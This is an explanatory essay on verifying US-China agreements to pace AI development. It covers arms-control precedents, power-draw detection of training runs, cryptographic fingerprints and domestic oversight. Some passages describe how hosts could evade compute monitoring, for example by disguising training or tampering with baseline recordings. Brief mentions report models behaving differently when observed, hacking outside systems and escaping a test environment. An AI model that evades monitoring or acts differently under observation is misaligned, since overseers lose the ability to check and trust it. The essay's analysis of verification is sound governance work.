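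The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification. Its members set up a group of experts in 1991 to study possible measures, and the United States rejected the resulting protocol in 2001. Wasil and colleagues report two American objections. Inspections might expose companies' proprietary information, which the drug industry had lobbied against, and a cheat could still hide work in facilities that the protocol didn't require it to declare. If both objections were right, the protocol would have intruded too much on honest companies while still failing to catch cheats. Coe and Vaynman expect no deal under those conditions.

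However, Daley notes that the protocol also failed because of disputes over export controls and defensive research. The technology made those disputes harder to settle, since the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. Daley places AI somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology. A large cluster of chips is easy to recognise, but the same chips can be used for both permitted and forbidden work.

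### What do these cases show about AI?

These cases support the idea that unrelated secrets make inspections harder to accept, but they can't show how often those secrets decide the outcome. Coe and Vaynman chose three settings that differ widely in period, weapons and states. The settings are important because they account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but there are only three of them, and the Cold War cases all involve the same two rivals. Scholars also know how each negotiation ended before they judge how dangerous its inspections were, which could bias their judgment. Coe and Vaynman reduce this risk by quoting what officials said at the time, although they have fewer Soviet records than American ones.

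Baker is cautiously optimistic about checks on AI chips. He lists the obstacles they would face and looks for nuclear agreements that overcame similar or worse ones. For example, governments may hesitate to disclose where their data centres are, but Washington and Moscow told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. Inspectors have also worked close to secret warheads and centrifuges. Baker estimates that inspecting chips in data centres would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards, or less.

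His optimism depends on two preparations that he calls "tall orders". Engineers must develop secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing the data on them. Governments must also set up a limited inspection system that they can strengthen later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) builds on the comparison, matching chip registries to nuclear accounting and power monitoring to environmental sampling. The match between power monitoring and environmental sampling is weak, because computing leaves nothing like the uranium particles that nuclear inspectors look for.

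Baker also finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures. This is limited evidence of their reliability, because they have faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating. A system that catches only half of all attempts would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. The record would also omit any cheating that nobody discovered.

Past cases suggest that states need inspections when cheating is tempting and their own intelligence can't detect it, as with much of the work inside a data centre. Wasil and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that verification is essential, largely because the Soviet Union exploited the biological weapons ban's lack of verification. Its secret programme employed more than 50,000 people and lasted from 1973 to 1991. But Iraq and Syria cheated under treaties that had inspectors, and the interwar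 navies mostly kept to their limits without any.

Wasil and colleagues also expect governments to tolerate more intrusion if they think AI is more dangerous. Khrushchev renewed his offer of inspections after the Cuban missile crisis, and the IAEA gained its new powers after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon. A serious AI accident might have a similar effect. The IAEA could act quickly in 1991 because it already had inspectors, members and some unused legal powers. Governments with no AI inspection system would have to negotiate all of that after the accident, while their companies continued to develop AI.

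## How much would monitoring AI data centres give away?

Inspectors in an AI data centre might see a great deal that the agreement doesn't cover, because the chips that train AI models can also serve banks, hospitals or an army. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) offers two tests of how serious this problem is for a particular technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. If they are hard to tell apart, a monitor has to look more closely to find a violation. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy rely on the technology. A monitor who looks closely at a highly integrated technology will come across many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe applied both measures to 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and found a different pattern for each combination.

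| | Few uses | Uses almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: agreements, with many ways to check them | Warships and aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited access |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: agreements with intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, space weapons: almost no agreements |

They call the bottom right corner the "dead zone", because states there need close inspections but would give away too much by accepting them. They claim that technology makes agreement easier or harder when the politics are the same, not that it alone decides whether states agree. An AI agreement might separate forbidden from permitted work instead of military from civilian, but both tests still apply, and their results depend heavily on which use of AI the agreement covers.

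### Training, everyday use and weapons

A large training run is fairly easy to recognise with a sensor in the building. Thousands of chips calculate together, then pause to exchange results, about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that this cycle gives the site's electricity use a regular rhythm. Chips answering customers' questions don't produce this rhythm, because the mix of requests keeps changing.

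However, most agreements would forbid only some training runs, such as undeclared ones or those above a certain size, and a forbidden run has the same rhythm as a permitted one. The monitor therefore has to find out both whether training took place and how much. Vaynman and Volpe also consider a technology's uses harder to distinguish if its owner can switch between them quickly. A chip can switch from answering questions to training within seconds, whereas a shipyard needs far longer to switch from building freighters to building warships.

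Training is also highly integrated with other work, since a single cluster may handle research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A state could reduce this problem by keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites, as Harack and colleagues recommend, but it would then have to persuade its rival that no forbidden training run was taking place at the closed military sites.

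Everyday use of AI is harder to monitor. The same model on the same chip might help one chemist design a medicine and another design a poison, and only the text of their conversations would show the difference. A monitor who read those conversations would learn what every customer was working on. Rules about what people may ask therefore fall into the dead zone. Rules about which models a company may offer are more promising, because the monitor only has to identify the model.

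States may not be able to leave everyday use out of an agreement for long. Daley points out that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, can gain new abilities from extra computing while they do this, without a new training run.

AI inside weapons is the hardest kind to verify, and inspecting it would give away the most. According to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026), a model's code and weights (the numbers that training produces) don't outwardly show whether it will escalate a conflict. Testing the model may not settle this, because a model can behave differently when it is being observed. Arms makers also work with civilian AI companies, as Anduril does with OpenAI and Lockheed Martin with Meta, so an inspector who examined a weapon's software might also learn about a commercial model.

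Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. The promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, which Bessent described after the Shenzhen summit, is therefore among the hardest for inspectors to check.

### What a rival could work out from the data

Even a state that keeps every rule would give something away with each kind of monitoring data.

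| Monitoring data | What it helps to check | What else a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories and locations | Whether the country's compute adds up | Targets for sabotage, dependence on particular suppliers |
| Electricity use | Whether a site is training a model | When runs start, stall or fail; perhaps clues to a model's design |
| Computing logs | What the chips did, and for how long | Research priorities, pace of experiments, models not yet released |
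| Traffic between chips | Whether the chips did only the declared work | Code, training data or the model itself, if nothing filters the traffic |
| Test results | Whether a model has a dangerous ability | Where its safeguards fail |
| Incident reports | Whether the state gives the warnings it promised | Weaknesses that nobody has repaired |
| Visits and interviews | Whether records match the building and the staff's accounts | Site layout, security routines, employees whom spies might recruit |

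Researchers have already demonstrated some of these leaks in experiments. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) cites cases in which observers worked out a model's architecture, or basic design, from the magnetic field around a chip. A sensor that a state accepted as a simple check on training might therefore help a rival copy the model being trained.

Other leaks appear only when a rival combines several sources. In Daley's example, a series of brief compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of which chips were out of service could show how reliable the country's computing is. A rival could compare both with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers to estimate when the next model is due. It could also store the data and analyse them again years later with better AI, so the host has to guess what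 future systems might find.

Monitoring arms agreements overlaps with collecting intelligence, although *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) reports that the officials who do the monitoring tend to dislike that description. The overlap is smaller if the monitor receives only a conclusion. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a daily certificate of compliance would reveal at most 365 bits a year, about as much as 46 characters of ordinary text. By contrast, a power meter that takes two readings a second produces 172,800 readings a day.

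Counting the bits a source reveals puts an upper limit on how much a rival can learn from it, but doesn't measure how much the information is worth. A single missing certificate, for example, could reveal that a major data centre had failed during a crisis. Daley mentions recent research that measured and reduced what checks disclose in six narrowly defined verification tasks. The research is useful evidence that leakage can be measured, but Daley cautions that it doesn't show whether a whole agreement could keep secrets from a hostile state.

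### Why better analysis could mean less openness

The AI tools that help a monitor spot a forbidden training run can also help it infer other things from the data. Daley argues that this could set off a feedback loop. A state that fears what its rival might infer hands over less data. The rival is then less sure that the state is complying, and its domestic sceptics use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks need more access, which makes the first state more fearful. A technically better monitor could therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

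Suppose, for example, that a host can hand over up to ten streams of data, such as power readings and network records. Each stream lets the monitor catch another 8% of violations but exposes 5 units of the host's secrets. The host will accept 50 units of exposure, so it hands over all ten streams and the monitor catches 80% of violations. Then the monitor's AI improves, and each stream helps to catch 9% of violations but exposes 10 units. The host cuts back to five streams, and the monitor catches only 45%.

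The loop is not inevitable. In the example, better analysis doubled the exposure from each stream but hardly improved detection. If detection had doubled as well, five streams would still have caught 80% of violations. Better analysis might also make openness less risky. If a rival's AI can already work out the same facts from public sources, a state protects less by withholding data, and inspections would reveal little new. Daley makes a good case that the loop could happen, but nobody can tell from the argument alone which effect would be stronger.

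Daley's proposed remedy is "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system itself should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, so that the host need not rely on inspectors to ignore what they see. The host should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. In the example, if filtering brought the harm to the host from each stream back to 5 units without weakening the better analysis, the host could hand over all ten streams again and the monitor would catch 90%. Daley admits it is still conjecture that anyone can build such a filter for AI computing and defend it against a hostile state.

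### A sealed room for secrets

Harack and colleagues propose one way to filter the evidence. Data centres would contain devices built only for verification, which should be easier to examine than general-purpose computers. The states would also create a separate data centre, which both had verified, to run checks on secret material without either side seeing it.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes in more detail how evidence might pass through a system of this kind. The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* relies on commitments, which in practice are digital fingerprints. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a larger set of data. Any change to the data would change the code, but nobody can reconstruct the data from the code. In simplified form, the process has four steps:

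1. Devices on the data centre's network cables record fingerprints of the data that pass through, and the monitoring state receives the fingerprints.
2. The host keeps the data.
3. The monitoring state later picks some fingerprints at random. The host must put the matching data into a sealed computing facility, which would notice if the host had altered them.
4. The facility repeats the computation and releases an answer in a form that both sides agreed beforehand, such as whether the work matched the declaration.

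With random selection, the host has to expose very little, even to the sealed facility. If 1% of a site's records concealed forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the site had 100,000 records or a hundred million. The host also can't prepare for the check, because the fingerprints already fix what it must produce.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method for recording everything that enters or leaves a cluster. This record is raw evidence of what the computers did, and someone still has to decide whether that work was correct and allowed.

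A sealed facility would greatly reduce what inspectors see, but if a rival's spies got into it, they could read samples from every data centre in the country. The facility also couldn't check undeclared data centres. Small data centres would need the recording devices too, because developers may spread a training run over many sites.

### Six layers, and people in place of machines

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle verify compliance without the others. Security features inside the chips could record traces of what the chips do. Network taps could intercept data passing between chips, and sensors could measure physical signs such as power use. The other three layers depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

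The chip features could give the most detailed picture, but many existing chips may be too insecure to use and need replacing. Engineers could fit some taps and sensors to chips already in use. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or convincing those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

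Several layers of monitoring are more likely to catch cheating than one, but each layer may also leak secrets. Suppose each layer independently catches half of all violations and has a 10% chance of exposing an important secret. Three layers would catch 88% of violations, with a 27% chance of a serious leak. Six layers would catch 98%, but the chance of a leak would rise to 47%. The last three layers would add 11 percentage points of detection and 20 of risk, so a cautious host might reasonably agree to three and refuse the rest.

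Scher and Thiergart see human inspectors as a possible substitute for technology that isn't ready. Inspectors can count chips, check seals and guard the cables where a meter is attached. But the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that a person standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about what it is calculating without special tools. Inspectors who have those tools may learn more than the host state wants to reveal.

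A state that wants an agreement soon may therefore have to accept more intrusive visits than if it waited for better monitoring devices. The most secretive governments have the most to gain from those devices, so they have reason to help pay for the research even if they do not yet intend to sign an agreement.

### Auditing how companies divide their compute

Another approach is to check what share of a company's compute goes into making AI more capable. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this as a way to slow AI development without switching chips off. In their illustration, an agreement to slow down cuts the share of compute a company uses to improve its AI from 66% to 20%, while 51% goes to serving customers.

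The company would log all its computing jobs, noting which chips each one used, for how long and on whose behalf. For research jobs, the log would also record the code and data. AI tools and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into those that improve AI capabilities and those that don't, and the company would estimate how many chips stood idle. It would publish each category's share of its computing capacity, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classed as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would check the result.

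The log would reveal a great deal, because it would record the company's research day by day. The published shares would reveal much less, although a competitor could still learn how much of the company's compute was idle and how hard it was pushing its research. The scheme therefore protects secrets well only if the auditor does. The log would also omit some customers' conversations, which companies promise not to keep, so the auditor could not review them.

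Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to find loopholes. They argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried seriously to cheat. This figure is a reasoned estimate, not a trial result. If it means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported using 20% of its compute to improve its AI might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reported. At a company with a million chips, the difference would be 60,000 chips.

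An error of that size may be tolerable if the aim is to slow the whole industry, since most of the compute would still have moved to other work, but much less so if the aim is to rule out one secret project. The sorting will probably be the hardest part to audit, because some research makes AI both safer and more capable, and Dean and Larsen acknowledge that they can't define the boundary sharply.

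### What the tests have shown

Most of the checks best suited to a treaty are not ready, and most of the available ones would suit it poorly, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Engineers have started to close this gap. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, the hardware engineering firm Amodo describes its pilot on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The pilot uses network taps and repeats computations to see whether the results match. The start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes its findings, including failures.

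The clearest published results concern electricity. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded the power draw of one H200 chip 930 times, for five seconds each. Their detector separated training from other work with 97% accuracy, even on models that were new to it. They also tried disguising training in four ways, and a strengthened detector caught at least 99% of the training in three of the four cases.

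*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested an idea from Scher and Thiergart. The monitor gets temporary access to a chip, records what permitted work looks like, and afterwards flags anything that looks different, so it needs no examples of forbidden work. In Kimpson's test, also on a single H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

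That is an excellent result for one chip running a very small model. But if each chip in a 10,000-chip data centre produced false alarms at the same rate, monitors would get about 27,000 a day. They could reduce this number by combining readings from many chips, but Kimpson did not test that.

The method also depends on an honest recording at the start. When Kimpson left a kind of permitted work out of the recording, the alarm sounded almost constantly whenever the chip did that work, so the omission would at least be noticeable. But a host that tampered with the recording could hide training without setting off the alarm. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely, so the host would accept more intrusion at the start in return for less afterwards.

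A meter on the whole building would be less intrusive, and one that took only two readings a second would probably reveal little about a model's design. In computer simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, such a meter detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false alarm rate of 1%. Over a full day, it still detected at least 87% of runs that used the most effective disguise. In small experiments, training with that disguise took roughly two to four times as much compute to reach the same result. The method still needs a trial in a real data centre.

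Recognising training is easier than measuring how much computing took place. Kimpson and colleagues studied the measurement problem on real chips and found that, in the worst case, a monitor using power readings could not rule out hidden work as large as the machine's entire declared capacity. The uncertainty fell to about 6% of capacity when the monitor could also rerun the declared work and the host accepted several other restrictions. Nearly all of the improvement came from the host's additional cooperation, which a secretive state would hesitate to give.

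Cryptography may let data centres prove what they are running without giving away secrets, but it requires extra computing. In November 2026 Anthropic and several partners released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove which AI model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a test on a model with 400 billion parameters. An ordinary processor could check a proof in about 17 seconds, but producing one took 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

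That much extra compute would be impractical for every answer, but a company that proved one answer in a thousand would need only 7–9% more. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify an agreement to slow AI development, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026). The proofs would suit a rule that companies may offer only models that have passed certain tests.

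FlashProve works only on a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic throughout. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 answers from the ordinary version fully matched the whole-number version's preferred wording, so a company might have to change how it runs its models before it could use exact proofs. A proof that the right model gave an answer also doesn't show what the other chips in the building were doing.

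### Who would trust the monitoring equipment?

A state can reject a monitoring device because of who made it, even if the device passes every test. In 2025 China rebuked the American AI chip company Nvidia after US lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) links this episode to China's continuing scepticism about Western verification technology.

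In 2026 a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips, and the Senate's annual defence bill included a companion version, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*. The Trump administration had approved the export of some advanced chips to mainland China in December 2025, so Chinese companies might soon be buying chips whose location must be tracked under American law.

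Reliable location data would be useful in an AI agreement because it would make chip inventories harder to falsify. But Congress wants the tracking to enforce export controls, and Chinese officials would have little reason to believe that a tracker with that purpose would serve a treaty neutrally. They would have even less reason if someone abroad could also switch the chip off. Imposing tracking unilaterally could make it harder for Washington to win China's consent to similar equipment later.

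American officials would be just as wary of reports from Chinese chips. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with building checks into chips. This is a strong argument for separate devices, which don't depend on who made the chips and which both sides can examine before they are installed.

Some designers try to remove almost all need for trust. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which both sides must trust only simple analogue components that they can inspect. Everything else depends on repeating the calculations and comparing the answers, with physical monitoring as a further safeguard. If one side rigged a computer to report false results, its answers would not match those of a computer that hadn't been rigged. But repeating the calculations can't show that a computer isn't leaking data,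 so the physical monitoring would have to prevent leaks.

Governments will probably believe such assurances only if their own engineers have tried to break the equipment. Daley recommends that they begin joint tests before their negotiating positions harden. He cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of the verification system for the 1996 nuclear test ban. AI changes too fast for a programme of that length, so Daley suggests short rounds of testing that researchers and companies could start unofficially, to measure what each device detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

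## Who inside a country decides what is shared?

In the United States, engineers usually need a company's permission to attach a meter to a data centre. Companies also hold most of the computing logs, training plans and test results needed to verify compliance with an AI agreement. Even a government that wants to prove its compliance may therefore lack the evidence. It needs legal power to make companies hand over the data, and officials who can tell whether the data are accurate.

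### Oversight first, restraint second

*Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (Sytsma and Moon, RAND, 2026) presents a formal model of this problem, in which two rival states are racing towards AGI and neither can directly observe whether the other is complying with an agreement to hold back. In the first stage, each state decides how closely to supervise its own AI companies, beyond the rules it would have for domestic reasons. This supervision could include registers of computing power, licences, data centre audits and compulsory incident reports. In the second stage, which lasts until AGI arrives, each state chooses in every period whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret.

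A state can respond to an open race as soon as it starts. Secret cheating is harder to deal with, and the chance of catching it depends on the oversight the states built in the first stage. Sytsma and Moon therefore find that rivals without domestic oversight can't credibly commit to restraint, even if both want it. If American officials don't know which companies are training large models, they can't assure China that none are. And if China discovers a forbidden training run, it can't tell whether Washington ordered it or knew nothing about it.

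Fear of catastrophe can make up for some missing oversight, because a state that expects to suffer from the danger it creates has a reason not to cheat even if no one is watching. But only the risk of detection deters a state that would cheat just to reach AGI first and sees little added danger in doing so.

In Sytsma and Moon's model, verification also deters less as AGI seems to come closer. Monitors may still catch a state that cheats, but too little time remains to punish it. They conclude that only measures tied to what happens after AGI might still work then, and that states should develop these measures early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up. Tan also expects trouble late in a race, but from a state that monitoring has alarmed by showing it that it is behind.

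Mutual restraint may also never begin, because a state may doubt that its rival will ever make its industry visible. Suppose that each state loses 2 by building oversight and gains 5 from mutual restraint, which is possible only if both have built it. A state should then build oversight if it sees more than a 40% chance that its rival will do the same (2 ÷ 5). If the rival is more secretive and would lose 4, it needs to see more than an 80% chance. If each sees a 50% chance that the other will build oversight, the secretive state won't build it, and the other state won't either once it works this out. Both then gain nothing, although mutual restraint would have left the secretive state with a net gain of 1 and the other with 3.

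These numbers are invented, but they show why Sytsma and Moon say that the state more burdened by transparency determines whether restraint is feasible. Sytsma and Moon suggest reducing that state's burden with technical help or shared monitoring platforms. In the example, reducing it from 4 to 2 would lower the secretive state's threshold to 40%, the same as the other state's, and both could then go ahead.

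In the model, each state is a single player that chooses its own level of oversight, which leaves out most of the politics. A president may want oversight that the legislature won't pass, or companies may resist a law until it covers very little. Domestic oversight also makes honest declarations possible without making them more likely. A government that knows what every data centre in the country is doing can prove its compliance more easily, but it can also more easily organise a secret project and leave it out of its declarations.

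### What Washington can see

American oversight consists mostly of arrangements that companies can decline, as the table shows. The last row gives the Chinese equivalent for comparison.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who receives the results | Is it compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal framework under the order of June 2026 | Advanced models shortly before release | Government testers | No |
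| White House accord, September 2026 | Whether a company's safety controls work | A committee of the company's own board | No |
| Illinois law | Outside audits of frontier models from January 2028 | Independent auditors | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Risks from models in internal use, serious incidents | Department of Commerce | Only if it passes |
| Chinese registration rules | AI services for the public | Internet regulator | Yes |

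An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for the federal framework, and the White House discussed the finished version with leading AI companies in early August. According to *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026), companies can submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them. The threshold for which models count is classified, and the administration has kept the rest of the document private. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports objections from companies outside the leading group, which can't plan for rules they can't read. The secrecy also means the framework can do little to reassure China, which has no way of knowing what it requires.

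The framework may be less voluntary than its name suggests. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) calls it a secret licensing system in all but name. It also reports that the government used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks, and that OpenAI agreed to a controlled release of GPT-5.6. Both companies complied until the government reversed its orders, according to ARY News' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (2026). Washington can evidently stop a release, but only if it learns about the model in time. An AI agreement would require it to know about training runs months before any release.

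The White House accord came on 29 September. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. A company should:

1. monitor what its models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release;
2. have an internal team check that this monitoring works;
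3. hire an outside auditor or evaluator to check it again;
4. give an independent committee of its board the job of reading the reports and making sure that someone fixes the problems.

On paper, this covers more than the June framework because it starts during training. But the reports go to the company's own board, and the accord creates no legal duty to show them to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't appoint a common auditor or choose a testing method, so two companies could pass audits that checked quite different things. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

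A former negotiator for CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, compares the accord with that committee's agreements, which by law must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. In the accord, the leaders say they "believe" each company "should" set up the four layers. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* points out that nobody can show that a company broke a promise worded that way. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to meet regularly about standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but an inspector needs more definite commitments to check. The accord does say that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

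State governments have gone further. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027 and requires independent audits starting a year later, and state attorneys general have opened investigations into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. When the Center for American Progress described those investigations in September, it was unclear whether the federal government was conducting its own. So state officials might learn more about an AI accident than the federal officials who would have to report it to Beijing.

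Congress could close some of these gaps. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues describe the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026. It would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and to send the Department of Commerce periodic, confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. A separate bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, also covers models that a company has never released. Either bill would give Washington information it could send through its incident channel with China, but the provisions that Fist and colleagues discuss would not provide the chip inventories and computing logs that an agreement on training runs requires.

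The November elections improved the prospects for such laws. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that mandatory incident reports to Congress and whistleblower protections could attract very large majorities. An ordinary AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. The Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so strong rules would need many Republican votes or for Trump to change his mind.

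Even with new laws, the government would need staff who understand what they receive. In its full report, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, urges Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, at least $84 million a year. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* says that only the government has classified intelligence and certain kinds of expertise on biological and nuclear weapons. A company may therefore be unable to judge how dangerous its model is, and the officials who could judge may never see it.

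Wiblin raises the possibility that Chinese spies are already stealing the weights of American models, which would give the Chinese government fuller access to them than the US government has. Sharing test results with China would then reveal less than American officials fear. The companies that built the models would still have reason to object, because an official channel might help China understand what it had stolen.

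### What Beijing can see

The Chinese government has compulsory powers that the American government lacks. Since August 2023, companies in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. But the rules exempt systems that a company develops and keeps for itself, and they were not designed to track computing power, so the register is a poor record of which companies are training which models.

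This gap matters because the most alarming American accidents happened during internal testing. The Center for American Progress thinks China's leaders probably believe they have their own laboratories under control, and worry more about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. The leaders may be right about the pressure, but they wouldn't learn from a register of public services that an unreleased Chinese model had escaped its test environment.

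China may adopt stricter rules. When Xi opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, he said that AI must be secure and controllable, and some experts took this as a hint that Beijing might restrict Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download) if they caused security problems. Chinese state media have also suggested that China and the United States jointly test models for capabilities that could do serious harm, though one broadcaster wanted outside audits of American companies first. Through joint testing, each government would learn something about the other country's models and might learn something new about its own country's models.

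Beijing can also summon a company's managers and question them. They are unlikely to refuse to answer, though they might not answer honestly, as Saddam Hussein's trouble with his own officials suggests. Convincing Washington that the answer was complete would be harder. Hostile journalists, lawsuits or state prosecutors might expose a false declaration by an American company, but China has fewer independent people who could do so. The Chinese government may therefore know more about its industry than the American government knows about its own, and still find it harder to make others believe what it reports.

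### What the companies want

An AI company has commercial reasons to resist monitoring, even if its government supports it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the Americans, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work closely. They learn by copying the outputs of American models, reading about techniques that have worked, and sometimes spying. On these estimates, the information they get this way already saves them about seven months. An American company could reasonably fear that inspections would reveal more, both to Chinese developers and to its American competitors.

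Fist and colleagues think the fear is exaggerated for much of the relevant data. They argue that the leading companies in both countries probably know the general technical trends already, so publishing them wouldn't change who is ahead. Companies used to publish far more. In 2020, OpenAI described the design and training data of its GPT-3 model in detail, and in 2022 Google explained how a model's abilities grow with computing power and data. But Fist and colleagues make an exception for the newest breakthroughs and would not force companies to publish their science. They want legal duties to cover how companies manage risks, which is closer to the information required for an incident channel than for a cap on compute.

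Many people inside AI companies want their governments to be able to slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing progress if that became necessary, but it didn't call for a pause. It argued that this effort was needed because competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone.

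Some of the signatories were senior, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved. By September the letter had more than 1,300 signatures, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed it.

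Their first replies differed in urgency. OpenAI said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, while Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for tools to do so, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Google told Bloomberg only that it was committed to developing AI safely. Anthropic later called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible. After their models hacked outside systems, OpenAI and Anthropic paused training new models, but mostly resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

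These statements deserve some weight, but making them required little of the companies. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors. If all the companies slow down together, each keeps its place, and the leader may even prefer that. So a company can sincerely support a rule for the whole industry while refusing to go first. That support will be tested when somebody proposes a particular meter for a particular data centre. Two months after the letter, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all signed a White House accord that the government has no means of verifying, which shows that they will accept an agreement without verification when nobody asks for more.

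The word "lawful" in Anthropic's statement points to another obstacle, which is that competitors who agree among themselves to hold back their products may break competition law. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who didn't sign the letter, told a podcast that pacing must not feel like collusion, or like regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves. The legal risk gives companies a reason to want the government involved, since an agreement required by law is much safer for them than one they make privately. It also gives governments some leverage, because they could offer legal protection for a joint slowdown in return for computing logs.

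A government that wants more data could therefore start by promising each company that its rivals will face the same demands. The June framework makes that promise hard to keep because it exempts Chinese open-weight models. An American company can fairly complain that it shows its models to the government while a foreign competitor sells a similar model untested.

### How much proof is enough?

Once a government has the data, somebody must decide whether the remaining uncertainty is acceptable. In *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, Gallagher (1990) argues that evaluating another state's cooperation is a political problem in its own right, and that people use arguments about verification to get the security policy they already want. Officials, however, like to present the decision as a technical one. States agree on inspections when the important players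 at home and abroad want a treaty and believe that workable checks won't be too burdensome. Opponents of a treaty can make the practical difficulties worse.

Technical facts still constrain the decision. Daley, who applies Gallagher's history to AI, notes that instruments have detection limits, that evasion takes resources, and that engineers can measure how often an alarm is false. But measurements can't settle whether a 10% chance of missing a violation is acceptable to a government. That depends on how much it fears the violation, how much it values the treaty, and what it thinks will happen without one.

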